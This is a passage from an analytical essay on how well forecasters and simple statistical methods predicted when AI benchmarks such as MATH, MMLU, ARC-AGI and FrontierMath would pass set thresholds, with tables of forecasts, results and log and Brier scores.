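The burst of falls in 2018 and 2019 is a reason not to extrapolate the recent rise. A forecaster at the end of 2019 who expected the hazard of 0.64 falls per benchmark-year to last would have predicted about four falls over the next two years, which contained 6.4 benchmark-years. There were none, which had a probability of less than 2% at that hazard. A forecaster who thinks the present burst is as likely to end as to continue could average the chances of a fall within a year from before and after June 2024 (20% and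 57%), which gives about 38% for a typical prominent benchmark.

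## What forecasters said beforehand

The people who chose the signs of vulnerability already knew which benchmarks had fallen, an advantage forecasters don't have when they make numerical predictions before the outcome. Contests, surveys and bets since 2018 have recorded such predictions, both good and bad, for many benchmarks.

### Hypermind's forecasts for MATH

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each gave a full probability distribution. The first deadline produced these results:

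| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (altered images) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the intervals had been accurate and the four questions independent, two or more misses would have happened about 5% of the time.

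Forecasters expected the MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, a gain of 0.67 in log-odds, but the actual gain was 2.61. It came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published on the day the question resolved. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly optimistic.

Despite that coincidence, the contest's later forecasts were much too low. Its medians were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, and Minerva came within two points of the 2025 median three years early. The range for 2025 ran from about 40% to 60%, which implied almost no chance that a model would score above 85% on MATH by then. A model did so in May 2024.

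Part of the miss came from the platform, Hypermind, which capped how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote the RE-Bench forecast for AI 2027, ran into the cap on MMLU. He thought there was a 40% chance that his interval would have included the result without the cap. On MATH, he had not used all the width allowed, and he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even if the platform had let him put more weight on high scores.

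The small prizes, only about $20 per person per question, may also have contributed. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a separate forecast of the 2026 MATH score. Samotsvety could give its distribution any shape, and it put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile. So careful, well-paid forecasters thought MATH scores were unlikely to get much beyond 50% even with four more years.

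Steinhardt had expected less progress than the contest's forecasters did. When he saw their median forecast of 52% for 2025, he wrote that his own range might not have reached 50%. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have been even further off, although nobody had recorded their forecasts.

### A better second year

On 17 July 2022, when Minerva was already public, Steinhardt recorded his forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores as of June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the results and with other forecasts. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd had given similar distributions with slightly higher scores, and Steinhardt judged its forecasts a little more accurate than his.

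For MATH, he had listed possible improvements and guessed how much each would add:

| Possible improvement | Guess in July 2022 (points) |
|---|---|
| A better way to choose among many sampled answers | 8, perhaps up to 25 |
| More mathematical training data | About 5 |
| Better prompting to work step by step | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 |
| A better-trained version of the same model | 4, but unlikely to happen |
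| A larger model | A couple |

He thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, and the actual gain was 18. Afterwards he attributed about 11 points to GPT-4, which was larger and better trained than Minerva, and 8 to training it on its own step-by-step solutions, minus 1 because it had less specialised data. He had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data. The list still produced a good forecast, because most of the methods that raised the score were already known and only had to be applied.

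The forecasting contest's rules also affected the result. A better way to choose among answers added about ten more points, but it used training data that the question did not allow. Soon after the deadline, a GPT-4 system that could run code reached 84.3%. Readers disagreed about whether that counted, because the competitions behind the MATH problems ban calculators. With code allowed, the top score was within a point of the 85% threshold nine months before the benchmark fell.

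Hypermind did badly again on MMLU. Its median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, which Steinhardt said at the time was too low because combining the strengths of two existing models should already give about 74%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, far outside Hypermind's distribution. Steinhardt published his own forecasts in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, where a reader's comment cites a median of 83%, apparently from Metaculus.

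One contestant skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before OpenAI published it. This is a general problem in forecasting when a benchmark will fall, because a developer may already have the model that will beat it while outside forecasters are still extrapolating from older scores.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had 169 participants, some experts in a field and others *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven forecasting record. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and then revised their forecasts.

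By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
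| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. These figures exaggerate how wrong both groups were, because the four outcomes were not independent and better language models raised all of them.

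Steinhardt found that the superforecasters had started from outdated information. In the first round, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had already scored 50% by about the time those forecasts were due. The experts gave much higher figures, perhaps because they had heard of Minerva in time. By the final round, their median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. Steinhardt's own median was almost the same, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%. He attributed the difference to his calibration practice, since inexperienced forecasters tend to make their intervals too narrow.

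The experts' lead was specific to AI. Across all 38 questions, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. The participants also weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected direct air capture to collect between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere in 2024, but it collected 0.01 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two simple algorithms, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, and may have beaten the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which both algorithms forecast well, so the result does not carry over to benchmarks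 that rise suddenly.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for secondary-school students, is the best-documented case because several people forecast the same event years ahead. AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve and looked for something to bet on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano put 8% on an AI winning gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%".

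| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 3.77 |
| Christiano | 8% | 2.53 |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 2.45 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 1.83 |
| Early traders on Manifold | 40% to 58% | 0.92 to 0.54 |

Lower log scores are better, and the questions were worded slightly differently. Manifold is a play-money prediction market. A trader who had created a question there on the bet announced it in the comments on Christiano's post. Another trader thought the opening price was so wrong that he pushed it from 58% down to 40%. He added that the trade would tie up his stake for years, so few people had much reason to correct the price. The early price may reflect thin trading more than traders' beliefs.

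Christiano and Yudkowsky also agreed how far one result should move anyone. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit relative to Christiano, meaning that someone who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit. These amounts are the differences between their log scores in the two cases, measured in base 2:

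$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13.$$

Christiano first put the chance of gold below 4%, then raised it to 8% after reading past problems and checking the medal cutoffs. In the discussion on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explained that four solved problems are enough for gold in some years, some problems suit machines, and an AI would get several attempts. He kept 4% as his estimate for an AI solving the hardest problem. Raising his estimate for gold improved his log score by more than one bit.

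In July 2025, an OpenAI researcher announced that an experimental model had reached gold level on the International Math Olympiad under the contestants' time limits and without tools. Willison reproduced the statement in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The Manifold price went to 93%. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that the models that reached gold that year all failed on problem 6, usually the hardest. A year later, several systems solved all six problems.

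When Minerva appeared in mid-2022, Metaculus's expected date for Olympiad gold moved from about ten years away to about seven. AI reached gold in three years, although the Metaculus question also required the system to be open source, which would make the expected date later. By early 2025, the Manifold price was about 85%. Yet shortly before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* cited only two partial results. Google's specialised AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024, and the best general-purpose models could solve two of six on a similar American contest.

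Other bets are harder to use as forecasts. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* was right about the direction, but without the odds, readers can't work out what probability the bet implied.

### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest's survey on benchmark scores at the end of 2025 was open when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and Epoch AI reports the record score before and after that announcement. Participants could also add an 80% interval, a range that should contain the answer four times out of five.

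| Benchmark | Best score at the start (after o3) | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
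| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

Across the five rows, 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, almost exactly the intended share. Carlini's readers gave 90% ranges, but on one question at most half of those ranges could be right. The five rows cover only five questions, though, so they are a small test even with many forecasters. The OSWorld figure may also be out of date, because the result changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI's analysis.

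Participants gave two main reasons for their low Cybench forecasts. Some thought the benchmark would be hard but didn't extrapolate its existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest dangerous hacking ability and attract scrutiny. Any forecast of the best *reported* score should account for what companies choose to publish as well as what their models can do.

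Forecasters expected higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models reached. They argued that software repair suited reasoning models, that companies were competing for the top score, and that benchmarks usually finish quickly once scores start to climb steeply. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were mostly right and is puzzled by the shortfall. Faulty questions are an unlikely cause, since Epoch estimates that only 5% to 10% of the tasks have errors. In Epoch's own tests, 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model, still about six points more than the best single model had solved.

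The survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, which implies more than an even chance that scores would reach 85% by then. They reached 85% in April 2026. Judging by the survey's medians, forecasters expected only this one of the four percentage-scored benchmarks to fall in 2025, and none of them fell that year.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but it pooled forecasts made before o3, which were about 30% too low at the median, with forecasts made after it, which were about 10% too high. Epoch AI's analyst also forecast too high. In May 2025, he expected a score clearly above 50% and would have considered 75% reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. He later concluded that a problem's level was a poor guide to whether models could solve it and that he had overreacted to o3.

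The figure he reacted to, about 25% for o3, came from OpenAI's own test. The highest score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%, so a forecaster who extrapolates from a developer's score to predict independent results can start too high.

Forecasters' longer-term expectations for AI made little difference to their accuracy. Those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI notes that people can expect fast gains on benchmarks and still think general AI is far off if they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

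### Forecasts of the fall itself

Few people recorded a probability that a particular resistant benchmark would pass a fixed threshold. Traders did so for ARC-AGI-1 on Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, which offered several dates and limited running costs to roughly $10,000. OpenAI's o3 passed 85% on the public tasks in December 2024, but only in a run that exceeded the cost limit. The cheaper run missed by about two points, so the answer for the end of 2024 resolved as "no". One trader complained of losing play money by buying before reading the fine print. After o3, traders put the chance that a model would reach 85% within the cost limit by the end of 2025 at 91%.

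A forecast can also be right about its deadline but misleading about the months that follow. In 2025, one sceptic wrote that he would not be surprised if the best score on ARC-AGI-2 were still below 60% on 1 January 2026. The best score on that date was 54%, but the benchmark fell in April. He gave no probability, so we can only note that his statement came true.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, released in January 2025, suggested that models might pass 50% on the benchmark by the end of that year. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a median forecast of 51.9% for the best score before 2026, with a range of 40.1% to 62.5%, according to a list that accompanies Metaculus's *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022). The record stood at 65% by April 2026, so the paper's date for 50% was at most a few months too early. The paper's forecast was one of the better ones,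 perhaps because it concerned a score in the middle of the scale rather than the benchmark's fall.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a repeated survey of AI experts, whose median forecast of 14% for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 already looked much too low. In February 2026, the panel published its estimates of when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the forecasting of language models and superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) that the full report was less bullish than the institute's summary of it.

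Public guesses on the same question had differed widely. In *How well can large language models predict the future*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger quote the statistician Nate Silver's estimate that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen's reply of one to two years. Whose estimate was closer is still in dispute. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment reports that it hasn't found language models equal to superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also reports that professional forecasters at Metaculus still beat the models in every quarterly contest. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection shows that Silver and Cowen never specified a test.

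### Averages over many questions

Larger collections of forecasts look better than these cases. From December 2018 to December 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index ran a tournament on 100 questions about AI research. Ben Goldhaber, a Metaculus staff member, reported in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) that forecasters made 2,700 predictions, with an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions resolved by then. This beats the 0.25 of an uninformed forecaster, but it is weak evidence about sudden falls, because many questions had not yet resolved and the average depends on the questions' base rates.

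When an analyst reads off the forecast also matters. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 111 Metaculus questions on AI, 69 of which had resolved, and mostly used the site's forecast at the moment each question closed. By then, the answer can be nearly known. The Metaculus page for Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question about the end of 2024, shows a community forecast of 95% against a result of 94.8%. That forecast is from closing, three years after the question opened, so forecasters in 2021 shouldn't get credit for it.

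Forecasters can rely too heavily on the current record, even over a few months. In early 2021, Metaculus forecasters predicted the best score on COCO, a test of locating objects in photographs, four months ahead. They put half of their probability between 57.3 and 57.6, close to the existing record. A new paper then raised the record to 58.7. The gain was little more than a point, but their distribution was so narrow that the new score fell at its 97th percentile.

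### Whether the misses follow new methods

The sizes of these misses are easier to compare in log-odds than in percentage points. A positive number in this table means that the result was higher than the forecast:

| Forecast | Miss in log-odds | New method between forecast and result? |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | +1.94 | Yes: Minerva's specialised training and step-by-step solutions |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | +1.03 | None obvious |
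| MMLU, June 2023 | +0.88 | No: mostly a larger model |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | +0.57 | None obvious |
| MMLU, June 2022 | +0.45 | None obvious |
| Something Something v2, June 2022 | +0.12 | None obvious |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | +0.03 | Only for forecasts made before o3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | −0.18 | No |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | −0.55 | None obvious |

The largest miss, almost twice the next largest, followed a new method. It is the only clear case of this in the table, and the MMLU and Cybench misses happened without a new method. Seven of the nine results were above the forecast, which suggests that forecasters also underestimated ordinary progress. If the results were independent and equally likely to fall above or below the forecast, at least seven of nine would be above it about 9% of the time.

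FrontierMath allows a cleaner comparison, because forecasters answered the same question in the same survey before and after a new method became public. The median forecast was too low before o3's score appeared and slightly too high afterward. The Olympiad forecasts fit this pattern too. In 2022, before reasoning models existed, the tournament's experts put the chance of gold by 2025 below one in ten, while the Manifold price in early 2025, after such models had arrived, was about 85%.

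Forecasts made just after a breakthrough were much more accurate, with some tendency to overshoot. Steinhardt's 2022 forecast for MATH was slightly too high, as were the SWE-bench Verified median and Epoch AI's expectation for FrontierMath. Once a new method existed, forecasters could judge roughly how much it would raise scores within a year. They had much more trouble allowing for a method that had not yet appeared, even when they knew one might.

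## How the methods would have scored on past cases

People forecast benchmark scores much better after a new AI method became public than before. A *retrospective test* applies a forecasting method to a past date, using only what was known then, and can show whether a mechanical method would have forecast the years before a breakthrough better than people did. Pimpale and colleagues ran one, but only on versions of trend extrapolation. No published study appears to have scored all four methods on the same benchmarks, as the test below does. It uses five cases worked out by hand from public scores, so it illustrates how the methods fail but does not rank them.

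### Five questions

Each forecast may use only the scores and benchmark falls that were public on its date. Each question has a threshold and a deadline, and the set includes benchmarks whose scores did not reach the threshold.

| Question | Forecast date | Record on that date | Best score by the deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH at 50% by 30 June 2022 | 1 August 2021 | 6.9% | 50.3% | Yes |
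| Adversarial CIFAR-10 at 75% by 30 June 2022 | 1 August 2021 | 66.6% | 66.6% | No |
| ARC-AGI-1 at 75% by the end of 2024 | 30 June 2024 | 33% | 87.5% | Yes |
| FrontierMath at 50% by the end of 2025 | 15 December 2024 | 2.0% | 40.7% | No |
| SWE-bench Verified at 90% by the end of 2025 | Late February 2025 | 71.7% | 80.9% | No |

The first two dates follow the Hypermind contest. The FrontierMath date falls a few days before OpenAI announced o3. The SWE-bench Verified date is the day Pimpale and colleagues published a trend forecast for that benchmark. The ARC-AGI-1 question is about scores on the semi-private tasks with no cost limit.

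### Working out the probabilities

**Trend.** The forecast starts from the log-odds of the current record, adds the past yearly rise, and centers a normal distribution on the result. The standard deviation is 0.4 after one year, an assumption carried over from the earlier worked example, and grows with the square root of time. If a benchmark has only one known score, the forecast assumes no rise.

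All the MATH scores come from the paper that introduced the benchmark, so the trend has to run over model size instead of time. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports scores for four sizes of the language model GPT-2. Accuracy rose from 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to 6.9% with 1.5 billion. The paper extends a straight line in percentage points and estimates that 40% would take about $10^{35}$ parameters. A straight line in log-odds through the same two scores reaches 40% at about $10^{19}$, which is also out of reach. If models grew tenfold a year, the log-odds would rise by 0.22 a year, and the forecast for June 2022 would be 8.3%.

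*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists record scores on adversarial CIFAR-10 of 65.87% in October 2020 and 66.56% in March 2021. That is a rise of 0.07 a year in log-odds, whereas ARC-AGI-1 had risen by 0.17 a year. For SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues gave March 2026 as the median date for reaching 90%, with a 2.5% chance of reaching it by October 2025. A normal distribution fitted to those two points gives about a 16% chance of reaching 90% by the end of December 2025.

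The trend put the chances for MATH and ARC-AGI-1 below one in a billion, and the chance for FrontierMath even lower. These figures come from the far tail of an assumed curve, so the test sets a minimum forecast of 1%.

**Pooled hazard.** This method estimates the hazard rate by dividing the number of falls in the table of lifetimes by the number of benchmark-years, both counted up to the forecast date. There were 4 falls in 19.8 benchmark-years by August 2021, 7 in 31.4 by June 2024, 7 in 33.3 by mid-December 2024 and 9 in 33.5 by February 2025. The table uses a threshold of 85% for every fall, so the rate is probably too low for MATH at 50% and too high for SWE-bench Verified at 90%.

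The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives a benchmark that has stood for time $T$ a $t/(T+t)$ chance of falling in the remaining time $t$. MATH had stood for about five months with eleven left, so its chance was 69%. FrontierMath had stood for five weeks with a year left, so its chance was 91%.

In the trend-with-jumps method, jumps arrive at an average rate of 0.2 a year, and their sizes follow the fat-tailed curve used earlier, with a median of 1.5 in log-odds. Each jump has a 34% chance of being large enough for MATH, 45% for ARC-AGI-1 and 23% for FrontierMath.

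| Question | Trend | Pooled hazard | Laplace's rule | Trend with jumps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1% | 17% | 69% | 6% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 18% | 17% | 18% | 29% | No |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1% | 11% | 10% | 4% | Yes |
| FrontierMath | 1% | 20% | 91% | 4% | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16% | 21% | 62% | 22% | No |

### The scores

Each cell gives the log score, then the Brier score. Lower is better on both.

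| Question | Trend | Pooled hazard | Laplace's rule | Trend with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 4.61 / 0.98 | 1.77 / 0.69 | 0.37 / 0.10 | 2.81 / 0.88 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 0.20 / 0.03 | 0.19 / 0.03 | 0.20 / 0.03 | 0.34 / 0.08 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 4.61 / 0.98 | 2.21 / 0.79 | 2.30 / 0.81 | 3.22 / 0.92 |
| FrontierMath | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.04 | 2.41 / 0.83 | 0.04 / 0.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.17 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.25 / 0.05 |
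| **Average** | **1.92 / 0.40** | **0.92 / 0.32** | **1.25 / 0.43** | **1.33 / 0.39** |

The pooled hazard has the best average log and Brier scores of the four methods. But forecasting 50% every time would have beaten all four, with a log score of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25. The trend has the worst average log score because of two confident misses, while Laplace's rule has the worst average Brier score.

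### What went wrong with each method

The trend's forecast for MATH was nearly right for a model without special training. It gave 8.3%, and PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, scored 8.8%. The 50.3% came from Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They made Minerva by training PaLM on another 26 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They then had it write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer.

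| Step | Score on MATH | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier published record | 6.9% | |
| PaLM, much larger | 8.8% | 0.26 |
| Further training on mathematics | 33.6% | 1.66 |
| Majority vote over 64 answers | 50.3% | 0.69 |

Model size accounted for a tenth of the gain. The comparison makes the trend look slightly better than it should, because Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested an OpenAI model, davinci-002, which scored 19.1% without their training data.

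Hendrycks and colleagues correctly concluded from their own trend that large gains would need new algorithms, but they could not have known how soon those would arrive. They had tried asking models to write out their steps before answering, and accuracy fell. A forecaster who saw that result in 2021 would have had a reason to rule out one of the methods that worked a year later.

Widening the trend's error bars would improve some forecasts but make others worse. To give MATH or ARC-AGI-1 a 10% chance, the standard deviation would have to be almost five times as large. The same error bars would give adversarial CIFAR-10 a 43% chance of reaching 75%, even though its record did not move.

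The trend forecast is also sensitive to the date it is made. On 20 December 2024, five days after the date used here, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24% on FrontierMath. A line through 2% in November and 24% in December reaches 50% in early January. The forecast would have gone from 1% to near certainty within a week, and it would have been wrong, since the best score a year later was 40.7%. Epoch AI describes a milder version of this problem in the 2025 survey. The organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, and some forecasters apparently kept reasoning from the older record of 55% on SWE-bench Verified.

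Laplace's rule made the best forecast for MATH and the worst for FrontierMath because both benchmarks were new, and the rule gives any new benchmark a high chance of falling within a year. Its 69% for MATH was a success only because a forecaster who always expects new benchmarks to fall quickly will sometimes be right. Using a first-trial probability, as Davidson does, would remove most of the error on FrontierMath but also most of the success on MATH.

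The pooled hazard made no terrible forecasts because its five probabilities all lay between 11% and 21%. They vary only with the time window and the number of past falls. It gave ARC-AGI-1, which fell, a lower chance than any of the three benchmarks that did not reach their thresholds. Using a single rate for every benchmark is crude because benchmarks differ in ways that matter. In a regression on their 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found that age and the number of test questions had the most consistent effects on saturation, and the regression separated saturated benchmarks from the others very well.

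Adding jumps to the trend raised its forecasts for MATH and ARC-AGI-1, the two benchmarks that fell, but only from 1% to 6% and 4%. A rate of 0.2 jumps a year is too low to raise them further in such short windows. At 0.5 a year, the two forecasts rise to 12% and 10%, and the average log score improves from 1.33 to 1.08. But the other three forecasts all get worse, with adversarial CIFAR-10 given a 41% chance of falling.

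### When a higher forecast pays

A forecaster can calculate how frequent falls must be before raising a low probability pays. Suppose a forecaster can say either $a$ or a higher number $b$ for each of many similar benchmarks, and a fraction $f$ of them fall. Under the log score, saying $b$ gains $\ln(b/a)$ on every benchmark that falls and loses $\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ on every one that stands. The two forecasts do equally well when

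$$f\,\ln\frac{b}{a} = (1-f)\,\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

which gives a break-even frequency of

$$f^* = \frac{\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}}{\ln\frac{b}{a}+\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}}.$$

A forecaster who raises the probability of a fall from 2% to 15% gains 2.015 in natural-log score if the benchmark falls and loses 0.142 if it doesn't, so the break-even frequency of falls is $f^* = 0.142/2.157 = 6.6\%$.

Under the Brier score, the gain on a fall is $(1-a)^2-(1-b)^2$ and the loss otherwise is $b^2-a^2$. Both contain the factor $b-a$, which cancels, and the break-even frequency is the midpoint:

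$$f^* = \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

For 2% and 15%, this is 8.5%.

| Forecast raised from | To | Break-even, log score | Break-even, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 2.2% | 5.05% |
| 1% | 10% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 2% | 15% | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 20% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 14.9% | 25.5% |

The log score starts to favor the higher of two forecasts at a lower frequency of falls than the Brier score does, and this gap widens as the lower forecast approaches zero. If falls happen 7% or 8% of the time, a forecast of 15% has a better expected log score than a forecast of 2%, but a worse expected Brier score. A forecaster free to give any number would give 7% or 8% under either rule, so the break-even point matters only when choosing between two methods that give different fixed answers.

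We need to know how often benchmarks fall when their trend points to no fall, which is harder to find than the overall hazard. The closest figure in the table of lifetimes is for the six benchmarks that launched with a best score under 10%. Their hazard was 0.41 a year, or a 34% chance of a fall within a year. That is probably too high for an ordinary benchmark, because the six are famous tests and several of them fell in the recent burst. But a 2% forecast would score better than a 15% forecast only if the true chance were below 6.6%, about a fifth of that figure.

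### Why five cases cannot rank the methods

Someone who already knew the answers picked the questions. Two of the five (40%) ended in "yes", while the pooled hazard implied 11% to 21% for each. Any set of well-known cases will contain too many falls because people remember the falls, which is why a constant forecast of 50% did so well. Reweighting the scores so that only 2% of such questions end in a fall gives the trend the best average log score, 0.22 against 0.25 for the pooled hazard. The ranking changes when that share reaches about 3%.

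Hindsight also affects the methods themselves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes how information from after the forecast date leaks into retrospective tests of AI forecasters and makes them look better than they are. Hand calculations can have the same problem. The list of fifteen lifetimes dates from 2026 and contains the benchmarks that later became famous. The assumed jump size was chosen after o3's result on ARC-AGI-1 was known, so the jump model may have had an unfair advantage on that question. *Pitfalls* also warns that good results on a forecasting test may not carry over to real forecasting, even without leaks.

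Small changes to the protocol reverse the results. With one answer per problem, Minerva scored 33.6% on MATH, and the answer to the first question would have been "no". A deadline one day earlier would also have made it "no". Under the official $10,000 limit, the answer for ARC-AGI-1 would have been "no" too if the higher of ARC Prize's two cost estimates for the cheaper run is right. The table gives the average log score under each reading:

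| Method | Questions as stated | MATH counted as "no" | MATH and ARC-AGI-1 counted as "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 1.92 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Pooled hazard | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Laplace's rule | 1.25 | 1.41 | 0.97 |
| Trend with jumps | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

The trend line moves from last place to first even though no model or forecast changes, and Laplace's rule drops from second place to last when a single answer changes.

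Scores can also change after they are reported. On adversarial CIFAR-10, a model's score is its accuracy against the best known attack, so a better attack lowers it. RobustBench, the leaderboard run by Croce and colleagues, uses a fixed set of four attacks and excludes some types of defence that make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. It still lists a separate "best known" accuracy when another attack lowers a model's accuracy further. The best score so far can therefore fall, which breaks the assumption that it never does.

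Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found the same kind of problem in many places in the wider public record. He reviewed the evidence available on 12 August 2026 for 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. He wanted to fit a trend but concluded that the data did not support one without strong extra assumptions. He treats a score as depending jointly on the model, the benchmark version, the prompts or software around the model, the computing budget, the scoring procedure and the date. If any of the others changes along with the model, a trend line mixes their effects.

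Costa compared seven models' results on the old and new versions of METR's time-horizon test. On a logarithmic scale, the new results rose 1.21 times as fast as the old ones (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a model that doubled its result on the old version would be expected to raise it about 2.3-fold on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series would mistake the change of test for faster progress.

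Costa's second comparison was between MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, on which six models had results. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds and 1.31 in percentage points, so whether the successor measures progress at the same rate depends on the scale. The same choice of scale moved the forecast for MATH from $10^{35}$ parameters to $10^{19}$. A comparison of six or seven models can reliably detect only slope differences of about 25% or more. He estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 models tested on both versions.

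Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73.2%) came from METR's programme, so the record amounts to fewer than two equally weighted independent sources. The 73.2% probably overstates the concentration, because he chose systems for an analysis that needed METR's results, and the 52 appear to be two figures for each of 26 models. Counting each model once would reduce METR's share to 58%. The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa acknowledges that its percentages describe his sample. But its main point does not depend on them, because results that share tasks and testers can share errors.

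The five questions in the retrospective test also share causes. MATH and adversarial CIFAR-10 cover the same eleven months. Results on ARC-AGI-1, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified all depended on how quickly reasoning models improved after late 2024. If benchmarks in the same period have a correlation of 0.25, as assumed earlier, the five questions provide less evidence than four independent ones would.

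### How many cases would be enough

The number of past cases needed depends on what the test has to show. Suppose one method always gives a 2% chance that a benchmark will fall, another always gives 15%, and one of these is the true frequency. A forecaster could decide between them with about 30 independent cases by choosing 15% if three or more benchmarks fall and 2% otherwise. Three or more would fall about 2% of the time if the true frequency is 2%, and about 85% of the time if it is 15%.

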